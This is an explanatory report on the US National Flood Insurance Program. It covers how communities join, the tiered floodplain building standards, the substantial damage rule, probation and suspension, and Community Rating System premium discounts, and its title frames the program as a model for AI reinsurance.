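# US federal flood insurance as a model for tying public AI reinsurance to safety compliance

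## What federal flood insurance is and why it depends on local governments

The National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP) insures buildings and their contents against flood damage in the United States. Congress created it in 1968, and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) now runs it. FEMA sells coverage only in communities that adopt and enforce rules on building in floodplains. A community here means a city, town, county or tribe with power over land use. If a community does not join, nobody in it can buy a federal policy, no matter how carefully they have built.

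### Why private insurers gave up on floods

Private companies sold flood insurance from 1895 to 1927. Insurers stopped offering policies after the Mississippi flood of 1927 and more losses in 1928, according to the National Research Council's *Affordability of National Flood Insurance Program Premiums* (2015). According to FEMA's study guide *The National Flood Insurance Program*, flood insurance is hard to sell commercially because only people who live in floodplains want it, and they are fairly sure to file claims. A premium high enough to pay those claims drives customers away, a problem economists call adverse selection.

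The federal government continued to pay for levees and dams before floods and disaster relief after them, but neither kept people off the floodplain. The American Institutes for Research's *A Chronology of Major Events Affecting the National Flood Insurance Program* (2005) describes a 1958 study in which the geographer Gilbert White and colleagues found that more and more people were occupying urban floodplains, even in cities that were losing population. Federal spending had encouraged a belief that the government would deal with any serious hazard.

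In 1951 and 1952, President Truman proposed a national scheme in which private companies would sell the policies and the government would reinsure them. (Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy against their own losses.) Congress passed a flood insurance act in 1956 but never funded it. The cost of relief after the Alaska earthquake of 1964 and Hurricane Betsy in 1965 revived the idea.

White then chaired a federal task force, which in 1966 supported flood insurance but warned that it was "a tool that should be used expertly or not at all" (quoted in Knowles and Kunreuther 2014, *Troubled Waters*). The task force worried that premiums too low for the risk would encourage people to build in floodplains. If so, insurance without control over building could increase the country's flood losses.

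### The bargain of 1968

The federal government had no direct control over building, because local governments issue building permits. So in the National Flood Insurance Act of 1968, Congress offered federal insurance to residents of communities that agreed to control building in their floodplains. FEMA may sell insurance only where "adequate land use and control measures" are in place. It publishes minimum standards for those measures, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the National Flood Insurance Program (NFIP)* (2025), the standards have the force of law only because a state or local government adopts and enforces them.

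FEMA maps the flood hazard, sets the premiums and pays the claims. The community decides each permit application, inspects the construction and records the elevation of new buildings. FEMA can put a community that neglects this work on probation or suspend it from the program. Since 1990, FEMA has also offered premium discounts in communities that do more than the minimum.

The trade is awkward because the council that makes the promise does not collect on the insurance. Council members face the builder's anger when they refuse a permit, but if they grant one they should have refused, the owner and the NFIP bear the cost years later. FEMA concedes in its guide that public opposition may make a community less willing to enforce its ordinance fully. The Congressional Research Service also notes that FEMA can remove a community from the program for failing in its floodplain duties, but not for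 high losses alone.

Congress also decided that owners of new buildings would pay premiums that matched their risk, while owners of buildings already in the floodplain would pay less, since few of them had known about the hazard when they built or bought. Congress expected the subsidy to end as the old buildings disappeared over time. White's task force had guessed that subsidies would be necessary for about 25 years.

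### Why few communities joined before 1973

At first almost no communities joined. A community could not join until federal officials had mapped its flood hazard and worked out rates, and the mapping went slowly. When Hurricane Camille struck the Gulf Coast in August 1969, none of the flooded communities was in the program. At the end of that year the NFIP had four communities and 16 policies.

Congress responded with an emergency program that let communities join before their detailed maps were ready and offered limited amounts of subsidized coverage. By December 1971 almost 920 communities were eligible, still a small share of those prone to flooding. When Tropical Storm Agnes hit the East Coast in June 1972, fewer than 1,200 had joined. The American Institutes for Research chronology puts structural damage from the storm at $400 million and flood insurance claims paid at $5 million. Federal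 estimates of the number of flood-prone communities rose from 5,000 in 1968 to 13,600 at the end of 1973.

Investigators concluded that making insurance available had not been enough to persuade communities or homeowners to take part. Congress responded by passing the Flood Disaster Protection Act of 1973, which pressured both to do so.

The Act created the mandatory purchase rule for homeowners. A federally regulated lender may not make a loan on a building in a mapped high-risk area of a participating community unless the owner carries flood insurance. The rule now also covers mortgages guaranteed by federal agencies or bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored mortgage companies. The Act also cut off most federal aid for buying or constructing buildings in the floodplains of communities that did not join the program.

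At the same time, Congress dropped a penalty in the 1968 Act that had denied disaster relief to anyone who had been able to buy flood insurance for at least a year but had not. The penalty gave communities a reason not to join the program, because residents could buy insurance, and so lose relief for not buying it, only if their community had joined.

About 2,850 communities belonged to the program in December 1973. By the end of the decade more than 15,000 did, with around two million policies. Faster mapping must account for some of that growth, because the same Act ordered federal officials to identify and notify every flood-prone community. But the timing suggests that the insurance alone was never much of an incentive, since communities joined in large numbers once staying out cost them federal money. A community that leaves today faces a similar problem, because owners in its mapped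 floodplain who have federally backed mortgages must still carry flood insurance and have to find it on the private market.

### Flood maps and the base flood

The purchase rule and the building rules both depend on the Flood Insurance Rate Map, which FEMA draws for each community and the community must adopt into local law. The map marks the special flood hazard area, which is land with at least a 1% chance of flooding in any year. For much of that land, it also gives a base flood elevation, the height that water is expected to reach in a flood with a 1% annual chance.

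Suppose a riverside lot lies 10 feet above sea level and the base flood elevation there is 13 feet. The base flood would cover the lot with 3 feet of water. Anyone who builds a new house there must put the lowest floor at 13 feet or higher, for example on fill or piers. A buyer with a federally backed mortgage on the house must also insure it against flooding.

People often call the 1% flood the "100-year flood", a misleading name. If the chance each year is 1%, the chance of at least one such flood during a 30-year mortgage is 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, uses this figure in *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It* (2026) to explain why homeowners underestimate their risk.

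A house just outside the special flood hazard area on a flood map may face nearly the same danger as its neighbor just inside, yet federal law does not require its owner to buy flood insurance. The maps also become outdated. FEMA plans three to five years for a new one, and the work can take more than six.

### A direct insurer that borrows

The NFIP insures homeowners directly and pays their claims up to $250,000 for a house and $100,000 for its contents. Writers often call it a federal backstop, which can mislead readers into thinking it is a reinsurer. A reinsurer covers another insurance company and pays once that company's losses pass an agreed level.

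The original design was closer to a backstop for private insurers. In 1968 Congress authorized a pool of private insurers that would put their own capital at risk, with the Treasury as reinsurer for catastrophic years. According to the National Research Council, a program that sets all the rates and bears all the risk replaced this partnership within a decade. Private companies still sell most NFIP policies under their own names and handle the claims, but in return for a fee.

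The remaining backstop is a line of credit from the Treasury. When claims exceed the program's funds, FEMA may borrow up to a legal limit of $30.425 billion, and policyholders repay the loan with interest through their premiums. FEMA borrowed little until 2005, when claims from that year's storms, especially Hurricane Katrina, exceeded everything the program had paid in its history to that point. It has borrowed about $38.5 billion since 2005, according to *Flood Risk Mitigation*, Cackley's (2026) testimony for the GAO.

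Congress canceled $16 billion of the program's debt to the Treasury in October 2017 so that FEMA could pay claims from Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria. The Treasury has therefore in effect paid for part of the program's losses, although its support is formally a loan. The program still owes $22.525 billion, according to Horn's *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties* (2026), and FEMA has told Congress that it cannot repay the debt within ten years under the program's present structure.

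Since 2016, FEMA has also bought private reinsurance for the largest floods. For 2025, it paid $139.9 million in premiums for $757.8 million of coverage, which applies to a share of losses between $7 billion and $11 billion from a single event. Hurricane Harvey triggered the full $1.042 billion of the 2017 contract. Both coverage amounts are small compared with the program's debt.

### Who has cover and who does not

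The NFIP had 4.58 million policies in force in December 2025 and 22,745 member communities in March 2026. The policies provide more than $1.3 trillion of coverage and bring in about $4.6 billion a year. Private insurers have returned to the market on a small scale. The Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026) reports 643,467 private policies in May 2026.

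Many communities take part in the NFIP, but few households buy its insurance. GAO's *Flood Insurance* (2026) reports that 86% of high-risk properties had no NFIP cover as of April 2026. The number of NFIP policies has fallen from 5.5 million in 2010, although growth in private policies has offset the decline.

Most existing flood coverage is due to the mandatory purchase rule. GAO estimates that 43% of properties inside special flood hazard areas are insured, compared with 2% of those outside. The 43% rate is low for compulsory insurance, partly because the rule does not apply to people who own their homes outright and lenders do not always enforce it. Research cited by the Congressional Research Service found that 73% of mortgaged properties subject to the rule in New York City had insurance in 2016, up from 61% in 2012.

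The larger gap in coverage is outside the mapped areas, where GAO counts about 13 million high-risk properties. FEMA's maps largely omit flooding from heavy rain. *Takeaways From AP Analysis on the Flaws in National Flood Insurance* (Phillis and Wildeman, 2026) found that in the parts of eastern Kentucky that flooded in 2022, about 47% of properties were at severe or extreme risk and only 2.1% had flood insurance.

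A community's building rules apply to every new house inside the mapped flood area, even if the owner never buys flood insurance. Outside that area, the federal minimum generally does not require owners to follow such rules or buy insurance.

### What owners pay

For most of the program's history, FEMA priced policies using a few broad facts, chiefly the building's flood zone and its height relative to the base flood elevation. It began replacing this method with Risk Rating 2.0 in October 2021 and finished in April 2023. The new method estimates each building's flood risk from that building's own features and accounts for more kinds of flooding, including floods from heavy rain. Flood zones no longer affect the premium, but they still determine where the building rules apply and who must buy insurance.

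The method produces a full-risk premium, which would cover the building's expected flood losses and the program's expenses. Many owners do not pay it yet because Congress caps yearly increases at 18% for primary residences and 25% for most other policies. For example, if an owner pays $1,000 a year to insure a primary residence whose full-risk premium is $2,500, the bill reaches the full amount only with the sixth increase. The NFIP absorbs the difference until then.

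Cackley reports that 66% of the program's policies carried discounted premiums in December 2022. GAO did not expect 95% of policies to reach full-risk premiums until 2037, and it expected a total shortfall of $26.7 billion by then. Congress tried to raise premiums faster with a 2012 law, but reversed much of it in 2014 after homeowners protested. However high the flood risk, FEMA may refuse a policy only when a state or community has declared the property in violation of floodplain rules, so it relies mainly on local enforcement to prevent new high-risk buildings.

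### An authorization that keeps expiring

Congress has not given the NFIP a long-term authorization since the last one ended in 2017. Hemenway (2026), in *National Flood Insurance Program's Authority to Expire in December*, counts 36 short-term extensions since then. The current one runs through December 11, 2026. If it lapses, existing policies stay in force until they expire, but FEMA cannot issue new ones, and its borrowing limit drops to $1 billion. Simpson (2026), in *National Flood Insurance Program Could Lapse (Again) This Week*, lists two recent lapses, from October 1 to November 12, 2025, during a government shutdown, and for two days in February 2026. A town's floodplain ordinance remains law during a lapse, so the town can still meet the program's requirements while its residents cannot buy the insurance.

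In May 2026, a presidential review council proposed moving some federal flood policies to private insurers. The Congressional Research Service warns that this could make floodplain standards harder to enforce, because private coverage does not depend on how the local government regulates building.

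## What a community must do to join, and how it can be removed

A community joins the NFIP by writing floodplain rules into its own law and sending them to FEMA with an application. The *General Provisions* in the eCFR, the government's online Code of Federal Regulations, require it to apply for its whole territory, so a city cannot enroll its suburbs and leave out a risky waterfront. The community must also name an official or agency to run the program locally, commit to keeping public records of the lowest floor's height in each new building in the mapped floodplain, and report to FEMA every one or two years.

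A community's floodplain rules must be legally enforceable, so only advising builders is not enough. Under the eCFR's *Criteria for Land Management and Use*, the rules must apply to public as well as private land and override any weaker local law. Section 60.3 of the criteria sets the minimum the rules must contain.

### How the minimum standards tighten as maps improve

Section 60.3 has six levels of standards, lettered (a) to (f). A community's level depends on how much flood data FEMA has supplied, because a town cannot require builders to meet a flood elevation that nobody has calculated. When FEMA supplies new data, the community has six months to adopt the matching standards.

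Level (a) is for communities with no federal flood map. They must require a permit for all development in their territory, so that officials can check whether the site is likely to flood. "Development" includes mining, paving, filling, drilling and storing equipment as well as building, because all of these can change where floodwater goes. On flood-prone sites, builders must anchor the structure, use materials that resist flood damage and keep water out of the electrical and heating equipment. Level (a) does not set a required floor height.

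At level (b), FEMA has mapped the special flood hazard area but has not worked out how high the water would rise. The community has to require permits only inside that area. Anyone planning a development of more than 50 lots or 5 acres, whichever is less, must supply base flood elevations for it. For smaller projects, local officials must look for elevation data from state, federal or other sources and make reasonable use of what they find.

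The best-known rule applies at level (c), once FEMA has published base flood elevations. The lowest floor of a new home, including any basement, must be at or above the base flood elevation. On the riverside lot described earlier, with its base flood elevation of 13 feet, this rules out a basement unless FEMA has granted the community an exception. The owner may enclose the space under a raised house for parking, storage or access, but the walls need openings that let floodwater in and out to equalize the pressure on both sides. The standard requirement is one square inch of opening per square foot of enclosed space. Shops and offices may sit below the base flood elevation if they are watertight up to that height and an engineer or architect certifies the design.

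Level (c) also protects neighbors, since fill and buildings displace floodwater onto other land. The community may approve a project only if someone has shown that the project, combined with all existing and expected development, would not raise the base flood by more than one foot anywhere in the community. Other development is included because many small projects can add up to a large rise.

At level (d), FEMA has supplied enough data for the community to mark out a floodway, which is the river channel plus enough land beside it to carry the base flood without raising the water by more than one foot. Nobody may build or add fill in the floodway without an engineering analysis showing that the project would not raise the water level during the base flood at all. At both levels, a community can approve a larger rise only if FEMA first agrees to revise the flood map.

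GAO's *National Flood Insurance Program* (2020) summarizes these rules as a requirement that development "must not increase the flood hazard on other properties". The federal minimum is looser. If landowners fill in everything outside the floodway, the base flood can rise by up to a foot, and a neighbor who built exactly to the 13-foot elevation could have a foot of water in the house.

Level (e) covers coasts where waves add to the force of the water. New buildings must stand on pilings or columns, landward of the average high-tide line. The bottom of the lowest horizontal beam must be at or above the base flood elevation. Inland, the rule applies to the floor instead. If the beam and floor together are 2 feet thick and the base flood elevation is 13 feet, the floor must be at 15 feet or higher. Owners must leave the space underneath open or enclose it with light walls that break away in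 a flood without damaging the building above. They may not use fill to support the building, and they may not alter sand dunes or mangroves in ways that would increase flood damage.

The other levels get stricter as FEMA learns more about the hazard, but the last level, (f), partly reverses this trend. It covers places where a levee or other flood protection is being restored. Because that protection is expected to return, the floor of a new building in the built-up parts of these areas may be as little as 3 feet above the ground, even if the base flood elevation is higher.

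Communities may set stricter standards than the program requires. GAO cites Harris County, Texas, which requires new buildings to be 2 feet above the base flood elevation, and Key West, Florida, which requires 1 foot. Without such a margin, a builder who follows an outdated map can comply and still put the floor too low.

Communities can also grant variances, which are exemptions for individual projects. The applicant has to show good cause and exceptional hardship, and the project may not raise flood heights or create new dangers to the public. Variances for new buildings are generally for lots of half an acre or less among existing buildings that are below the base flood elevation. A variance doesn't lower the insurance premium, and the community has to warn the applicant in writing that coverage could cost as much as $25 for every $100 insured, or $50,000 a year on a $200,000 policy. FEMA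 can review a community's variances and begin sanctions if it finds a pattern of misuse.

### The substantial damage rule

The minimum standards apply to new buildings and to major work on old ones. A house built at ground level in 1960 can therefore stay at ground level as long as it needs only minor work. Unit 8 of FEMA's course for local officials, *Substantial Improvement/Damage* (2013), describes major work as the "one time" when local regulation can reduce flood damage to existing buildings.

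Damage from any cause, including fire, is substantial if restoring the building would cost at least 50% of its market value before the damage. The owner of a substantially damaged building in the special flood hazard area must bring it up to the standards for new construction, which usually means raising it. The same 50% test applies to voluntary work such as an extension.

A local official decides whether a building is substantially damaged. The official estimates the repair cost, determines the building's market value before the damage, compares the two and, if the cost is at least 50% of the value, requires a permit for work that meets current standards. These four steps come from a chapter of FEMA's desk reference, *Making Substantial Improvement and Substantial Damage Determinations* (2013). The market value excludes the land, so a cheap house on an expensive beachfront lot can reach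 the 50% threshold with fairly modest damage.

Suppose a flood damages a house worth $200,000, which makes the threshold $100,000. The first two rows of the table show repair costs just below and just above it. The last two rows show the same damage as the second row, but with one of the estimates changed.

| Building value before the flood | Repair estimate | Repairs as share of value | What the owner must do |
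|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $95,000 | 47.5% | Repair at the old height |
| $200,000 | $105,000 | 52.5% | Meet the standards for new buildings |
| $200,000 | $99,000 | 49.5% | Repair at the old height |
| $215,000 | $105,000 | 48.8% | Repair at the old height |

An owner facing $105,000 of repairs can escape the rule if the estimate falls by a little over $5,000 or the valuation rises by a little over $10,000. The savings can be much larger than either change. If raising the house would cost $90,000, for example, an owner with federal flood insurance could get up to $30,000 toward it from a part of the policy called Increased Cost of Compliance, on top of the claim for the damage, but would have to pay at least $60,000 themselves. Raising the house would also reduce future flood damage, but the owner has to pay for it soon after the flood, often when the family is living somewhere else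 and wants to go home.

Local officials have reasons to go along with this. After a flood, residents want to rebuild quickly and may press the town to waive the rule. A finding of substantial damage angers the owner and creates more work for the building department, and a finding of 49% avoids both problems. Some communities may also be unable to keep up with the work. Officials in eight of the 19 communities GAO visited had trouble finding or keeping enough staff for floodplain work such as damage assessments. One community had let owners begin repairs immediately without a permit, which made it hard for inspectors to tell how bad the damage had been.

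An official can reach a convenient answer without lying, because FEMA accepts several ways of finding a building's market value. These are a professional appraisal, a property tax assessment adjusted to approximate the market price, the cost of replacing the building less depreciation, and a qualified local official's own estimate. The methods can give different figures for the same house, so the choice of method may decide a case near the threshold. The community also writes its own definition of market value into its regulations, as a FEMA regional director confirmed during a dispute over valuations in Lee County, Florida (Bell, 2023).

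FEMA tries to limit discretion in deciding whether a building is substantially damaged. Owners must count donated materials and their own labor as repair costs, according to FEMA's *Substantial Damage Quick Guide*. An insurance adjuster's estimate cannot be the only basis for the decision. FEMA's training page *Substantial Damage Best Practices* recommends that a community choose one defensible valuation method and use it for every building.

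According to the same page, owners may appeal with better information, such as a certified appraisal. This is fair to an owner whom the town has assessed wrongly, but it probably corrects errors in only one direction, because an owner at 52% has good reason to pay for an appraisal and one at 48% has no reason to question the result.

### Suspension for failing to adopt the rules

FEMA treats a community that fails to adopt adequate rules differently from one that adopts them but fails to enforce them. In the first case, the eCFR's *Suspension of community eligibility* sets a fixed timetable. The community has six months to adopt new standards and is suspended if it misses the deadline.

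If FEMA supplies new flood elevations on January 1, for example, the community has until July 1 to submit an adequate ordinance. If the community has sent nothing by early April, FEMA notifies it that 90 days remain. If it has sent an inadequate ordinance, FEMA lists the defects and the time left to fix them. By June 1, FEMA must send a final written notice to the community and the state and publish a notice of the coming loss of eligibility. FEMA suspends the community on July 1 unless an adequate ordinance arrives first.

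FEMA can judge whether a community's rules are adequate by comparing its ordinance with the federal minimum, so it has little to investigate. It also has little room to be lenient, because the statute requires communities to adopt adequate rules and FEMA cannot waive that requirement. A community that repeals its ordinance or weakens it below the minimum faces suspension on 30 days' notice.

To rejoin, a community submits adequate rules for FEMA to approve. If the community allowed development that made flooding worse while it was out of the program, FEMA may first require it to undo as much of the harm as possible, or may readmit it on probation. A community can also leave voluntarily by passing a measure to withdraw, and it can apply again later.

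### Probation and suspension for failing to enforce them

A community with a good ordinance may still ignore substantial damage or approve houses that are too low. These failures are harder to establish because someone has to compare permits and buildings with the rules, as FEMA does in its compliance audits. The regulation makes a community subject to probation if it "fails to adequately enforce" its rules, but doesn't specify how many violations count as inadequate enforcement. FEMA decides that, and also when to start the process. GAO found in 2020 that FEMA's guidance set no limit on how long a problem could remain open before enforcement began.

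Before putting a community on probation, FEMA gives it 90 days' written notice with a list of the problems. FEMA also notifies every policyholder 90 days ahead, issues a press release at least 60 days ahead, and alerts the community's members of Congress. The community avoids probation if it fixes the problems within the 90 days, and the publicity gives local leaders a political reason to do so.

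The community has to correct defects in its procedures and remedy existing violations "to the maximum extent possible". Raising a finished house or removing it from a floodway may be impractical. If full compliance is impossible, the regulations accept steps that reduce the harm. These include protecting the building from floods, using the penalties in the local ordinance to deter similar violations, and reducing the federal government's financial exposure to the building. A community can therefore meet the requirement while some of the buildings in violation remain too low.

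During probation, residents can still buy and renew flood insurance, but each policy carries a $50 surcharge. The surcharge rose from $25 to $50 in October 1992 and hasn't changed since. According to FEMA's *Surcharge (Insurance)*, policyholders pay it for a full year even if the community fixes its problems sooner, and for another year if probation lasts even a day past the first year. Probation can continue for up to a year after the community has fixed all its problems.

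The $50 surcharge is small, adding roughly 5% to the average of about $1,000 a year that the NFIP collects per policy. In a small community, the total can be trivial. In September 2022, FEMA announced that it would put Moffett, Oklahoma, a town of 128 people, on probation unless it fixed its violations or produced an acceptable plan, according to Insurance Journal's *Oklahoma Town Facing Probation From National Flood Insurance Program* (2022). The town had only nine policies, so the surcharge would have come to $450 a year, including $200 on policies for the public schools. FEMA had by then spent three years trying to resolve the problems through letters, calls, a town meeting and an audit.

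The surcharge also falls on the wrong people. Someone who raised a house to the correct height pays the same $50 as a neighbor who did not, while the council that neglected the rules pays it only on policies for its own buildings. Probation probably works mainly through embarrassment and the threat of suspension.

A community that misses the deadlines FEMA sets during probation can be suspended. It has 30 days to argue against suspension, and FEMA may hold a hearing. FEMA must then give 30 days' written notice, publish notice of the coming loss of eligibility and issue another press release. The notice periods between the first warning and suspension add up to several months, not counting probation, which has no fixed length.

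Reinstatement is harder for a community removed for failing to enforce its rules than for one removed for failing to adopt an ordinance. The local government must pass a measure reaffirming that it intends to enforce the rules and show what it has done to correct the problems. FEMA can then readmit the community on probation, or wait up to a year before readmitting it to see whether it enforces them.

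### What residents lose when FEMA suspends their community

Residents of a suspended community, including those outside the special flood hazard area, cannot buy federal flood insurance or renew the policies they have. FEMA may cancel a policy sold or renewed during the suspension, even if neither the agent nor the buyer knew the community was suspended.

Under a 1973 law, residents of the special flood hazard area also lose federal aid for buying, building or repairing property there. Federal agencies may not guarantee new mortgages in the area, and Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac may not buy them. Owners who already have federally backed mortgages must switch to private flood insurance, and they may find it harder to sell because buyers cannot get new federally backed loans.

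The regulation bans federal financial assistance, which does not obviously include a loan that a bank makes with its own money and keeps. A buyer whose bank planned to sell the loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac would still have to find another lender. Local governments sometimes describe the mortgage penalty more broadly. For example, *Consequences of Non-Compliance with NFIP Regulations*, from Pinellas County, Florida, warns residents that no federally insured bank could lend in the hazard area.

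The third loss is federal disaster aid. If a suspended community floods, most federal disaster aid for buildings in the hazard area is unavailable, including money for repairs, and households there lose federal aid for housing and personal property. The restriction applies only to floods, so residents could still get help after a tornado. Pinellas County adds that it would lose access to federal grants for infrastructure in the hazard area and would have to return some grants already in use.

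Suspension is therefore far more severe than the $50 surcharge. As a penalty between the two, FEMA can reduce or remove the premium discounts, of up to 45%, that residents of some communities receive under the voluntary Community Rating System. On a $1,000 premium, losing a 10% discount costs $100, twice as much as the surcharge. In a letter to Fort Myers Beach, Florida, FEMA (2023) warned that incorrect substantial damage findings could lead to loss of the discounts, probation or suspension.

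Suspension also leaves people without flood insurance where the local government has been allowing unsafe building. After the community rejoins the program, FEMA charges full-risk premiums for any house built during the suspension, which is a lasting cost to the owner.

### Denying insurance to a single building

Under Section 1316 of the 1968 Act, FEMA must refuse to sell or renew flood insurance for a building if a state or local authority declares that it violates the authority's floodplain rules. This penalty doesn't affect the building's neighbors. FEMA's *Community Compliance Program* presents the separate sanctions for communities and individual buildings as a way to direct enforcement at whoever is responsible.

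The Code of Federal Regulations' *Implementation of Section 1316 of the National Flood Insurance Act of 1968* requires the declaration to identify the property and its owner, cite the rule the building violates, and show that the authority has the power to make the finding. The declaration must also include evidence that the owner received notice of the violation and the coming loss of insurance. To restore coverage, the authority must withdraw the declaration, explain why, and document the work that brought the building into compliance.

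FEMA can use section 1316 only when a state or community asks it to. FloodSmart's *Denials*, a FEMA page for insurance agents, describes the section as support for communities that cannot get an owner to comply by other means. Section 1316 is much less useful when the town approved the building, because officials would have to declare their own permit a mistake and take away a resident's insurance.

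A community on probation may have a stronger reason to have a building refused insurance, because refusal reduces the federal government's financial exposure, which is one accepted way to remedy a violation that cannot be fully corrected. But the building stays where it is, and its occupants face the same flood risk as before. An owner without a mortgage can go on living there uninsured.

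## How the Community Rating System turns local measures into premium discounts

Probation and suspension punish communities that fall short of the minimum standards but give no community a reason to exceed them. In 1990 FEMA introduced the Community Rating System (CRS), under which it scores what a community does beyond the minimum and discounts residents' flood insurance accordingly. Congress wrote the system into law in 1994, according to FEMA's *Appendix 2. NFIP CRS Biennial Report to Congress*. The law requires discounts but, as GAO notes, lets FEMA decide how large they are and which local measures earn them.

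GAO counted 1,504 communities with a discount in April 2023, only about 7% of the NFIP's members, but they include most of the communities with many policies. FEMA's *Community Rating System* (2021) reports that a similar number of communities accounted for more than 70% of all NFIP policies.

One likely reason is that the total savings grow with the number of policies, while much of the work does not. The Oklahoma town of Moffett, for example, has nine policies. At the average premium of about $1,000, a 25% discount would save its policyholders a total of $2,250 a year, which would not pay for much of an official's time. The same discount would save residents of a city with 10,000 policies $2.5 million a year.

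### Nineteen ways to earn points

A community earns points under 19 activities, which FEMA sorts into four groups.

| Group | Activities that earn points |
|---|---|
| Public information | Keeping elevation records for new buildings; answering questions about flood maps; outreach projects; disclosure of flood hazards to buyers; a library or website on floods; advice to owners on protecting buildings; promoting flood insurance |
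| Mapping and regulations | Mapping areas that FEMA has not mapped; keeping flood-prone land free of development; building rules stricter than the minimum; maintaining flood data; managing stormwater |
| Flood damage reduction | Planning for flood hazards; buying buildings and moving them out of the floodplain; raising or floodproofing buildings; inspecting and maintaining drainage |
| Warning and response | Flood warnings and emergency response; levee inspections and plans for levee failure; dam safety and plans for dam failure |

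Each activity is made up of smaller elements, more than 100 in all, according to ISO's *Community Rating System (CRS) Program*. ISO, the Insurance Services Office, is a private company that rates risks for insurers. It helped FEMA design the system, which resembles the one fire insurers use to grade towns into classes.

Communities choose which activities to take up, so two towns with the same score may have adopted very different measures. One may have kept a large stretch of riverbank as parkland, while the other has stricter building rules, a good warning system and an outreach program. FEMA adjusts the points based on how much of the floodplain a measure covers. It also adjusts the points for mapping and regulation to reflect growth in the surrounding county, since building rules matter more where more people are building.

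Some points reward work the community did not do itself. The dam activity, for example, gives credit for a state's dam safety program. FEMA's *Addendum to the 2017 CRS Coordinator's Manual* (2021) added credit for states that require insurance agents to keep up their flood insurance training.

The 2021 addendum also introduced points for communities that plan how to handle substantially damaged buildings and prepare for damage assessments before a flood. Communities earn these points for having the plan and procedures, so the points do not guarantee that officials will apply the 50% rule strictly after a flood.

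### From points to a discount

FEMA adds up the points and places the community in one of ten classes. Each 500 points is worth another 5% off the premium.

| Class | Points | Discount |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0–499 | None |
| 9 | 500–999 | 5% |
| 8 | 1,000–1,499 | 10% |
| 7 | 1,500–1,999 | 15% |
| 6 | 2,000–2,499 | 20% |
| 5 | 2,500–2,999 | 25% |
| 4 | 3,000–3,499 | 30% |
| 3 | 3,500–3,999 | 35% |
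| 2 | 4,000–4,499 | 40% |
| 1 | 4,500 or more | 45% |

Most communities enter at Class 9 or 8, and relatively few advance much further. Only 454 of the 1,504 communities GAO counted had a discount of 20% or more.

Because the discount rises in steps, the value of a new measure depends on how many points the community already has. A town with 2,480 points can move up a class with one modest outreach project, while a town with 2,510 needs another 490 points before its residents save anything more. The second town might reasonably decide that a new ordinance is not worth arguing over.

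### What the better classes require

In addition to requiring points, FEMA sets prerequisites for certain classes so that a community cannot earn a large discount from easy activities while leaving its building rules at the federal minimum. The 2021 addendum made several of these prerequisites stricter.

To join the Community Rating System, a community must fully comply with the NFIP's minimum standards. To reach Class 9, it must also insure its own buildings in the special flood hazard area against flooding and keep construction certificates for new and substantially improved buildings there. The main certificate is the elevation certificate, which records the height of the lowest floor. Other certificates cover buildings such as watertight shops and coastal houses on pilings.

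At least 90% of these certificates must be complete and correct at each annual review, and the community needs written procedures for managing them. FEMA advises officials to check the forms before allowing anyone to occupy the building, while they can still get mistakes corrected. The review mainly tests paperwork, because a form that accurately records a floor one foot too low is still correct, though it gives FEMA evidence of the violation.

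Since 2021, a community has had to require new homes to stand at least one foot above the base flood elevation, a margin known as freeboard, to qualify for Class 8. The requirement also applies to homes that owners substantially improve or rebuild after substantial damage. It applies wherever FEMA has determined base flood elevations within the special flood hazard area, except on land that earns open-space points.

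On the riverside lot with a base flood elevation of 13 feet, the lowest floor would therefore have to be at 14 feet, as would the furnace and most other equipment, including any in an attached garage. The garage floor can be lower if the garage has the flood openings that the minimum standards require.

A community can meet this requirement through its own ordinance or through a state building code. Where the state already requires a foot of freeboard, a town can qualify for Class 8 without raising its own standards, as long as it enforces the code. The prerequisite probably changes local standards more in states without such a code.

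Communities in Class 6 or better must meet the Class 8 prerequisites and have a good enough grade for enforcing their building codes. Class 4 requires points for a plan to manage stormwater across a watershed, and at least 700 points from a set of stricter building rules and open-space measures. Class 1 also requires at least 150 points for limits on floodplain development and incentives to keep land open.

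A town that misses a prerequisite can get a smaller discount than its points would otherwise earn. For example, a town with 2,600 points has enough for Class 5, but if it does not require freeboard, it stays in Class 9 and its residents get 5% off their premiums instead of 25%.

### How FEMA and ISO have checked the scores

To apply, a community tells its FEMA regional office that it is interested, then sends ISO an application with evidence for each activity. An ISO specialist reviews the documents and visits the community. ISO recommends a class, but FEMA decides and notifies the community, the state and insurers. New classes take effect on April 1 or October 1.

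After that, the community recertifies every year that it is still doing what it received credit for. ISO repeated the full verification every five years, or every three years for some of the better classes, until FEMA canceled the company's contract in 2026, according to *NFIP Code Blue*, from the Association of State Floodplain Managers (ASFPM). Between visits, FEMA has relied largely on the community's own reports, apart from the annual review of construction certificates.

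The 2021 addendum allows for some shortfalls in what the reviewer finds. It sets the verification threshold at 80% for floodplain and stormwater regulations and at 50% for most other activities, so FEMA is stricter about the rules that govern new buildings than about, say, outreach or drainage work.

A community can submit new measures to improve its class at any time, without waiting for its next regular verification. The specialist generally checks only the new measures, but reviews the whole program if the added points would move the community up by two classes. The community must also meet the prerequisites in force when it submits the change, so a town that earned its current class under older rules may have to adopt freeboard before it can move up.

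The five-year verification can also improve a community's rating. WGMD's *City of Lewes Earns Improved FEMA Flood Insurance Rating* (2026) reported in July that Lewes, Delaware, would move from Class 8 to Class 7 after its review, raising the maximum discount there from 10% to 15%.

### A worked example

The points below are invented, but they are a plausible mix for a mid-sized river town that has worked on its rating for some years.

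| Measure | Points |
|---|---|
| Elevation and other construction records | 60 |
| Map service, flood website and advice to owners | 220 |
| Outreach projects | 200 |
| Riverside land kept as open space | 650 |
| Stricter building rules, including one foot of freeboard | 480 |
| Stormwater management and flood data | 320 |
| Floodplain management plan | 250 |
| Drainage inspection and maintenance | 200 |
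| Flood warning and response | 200 |
| **Total** | **2,580** |

With 2,580 points, the town is in Class 5 if it also meets the prerequisites, and its policyholders can then receive up to 25% off their premiums. In a real case, the unincorporated areas of Riverside County, California, moved to Class 5 on October 1, 2026, according to *Riverside County earns advanced FEMA flood safety rating as El Niño approaches* (Gallegos, 2026).

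The discount applies to the full-risk premium. GAO found that the median full-risk premium was $1,288 in December 2022. For an owner who would otherwise pay that full amount, a 25% discount lowers the premium by $322, to $966.

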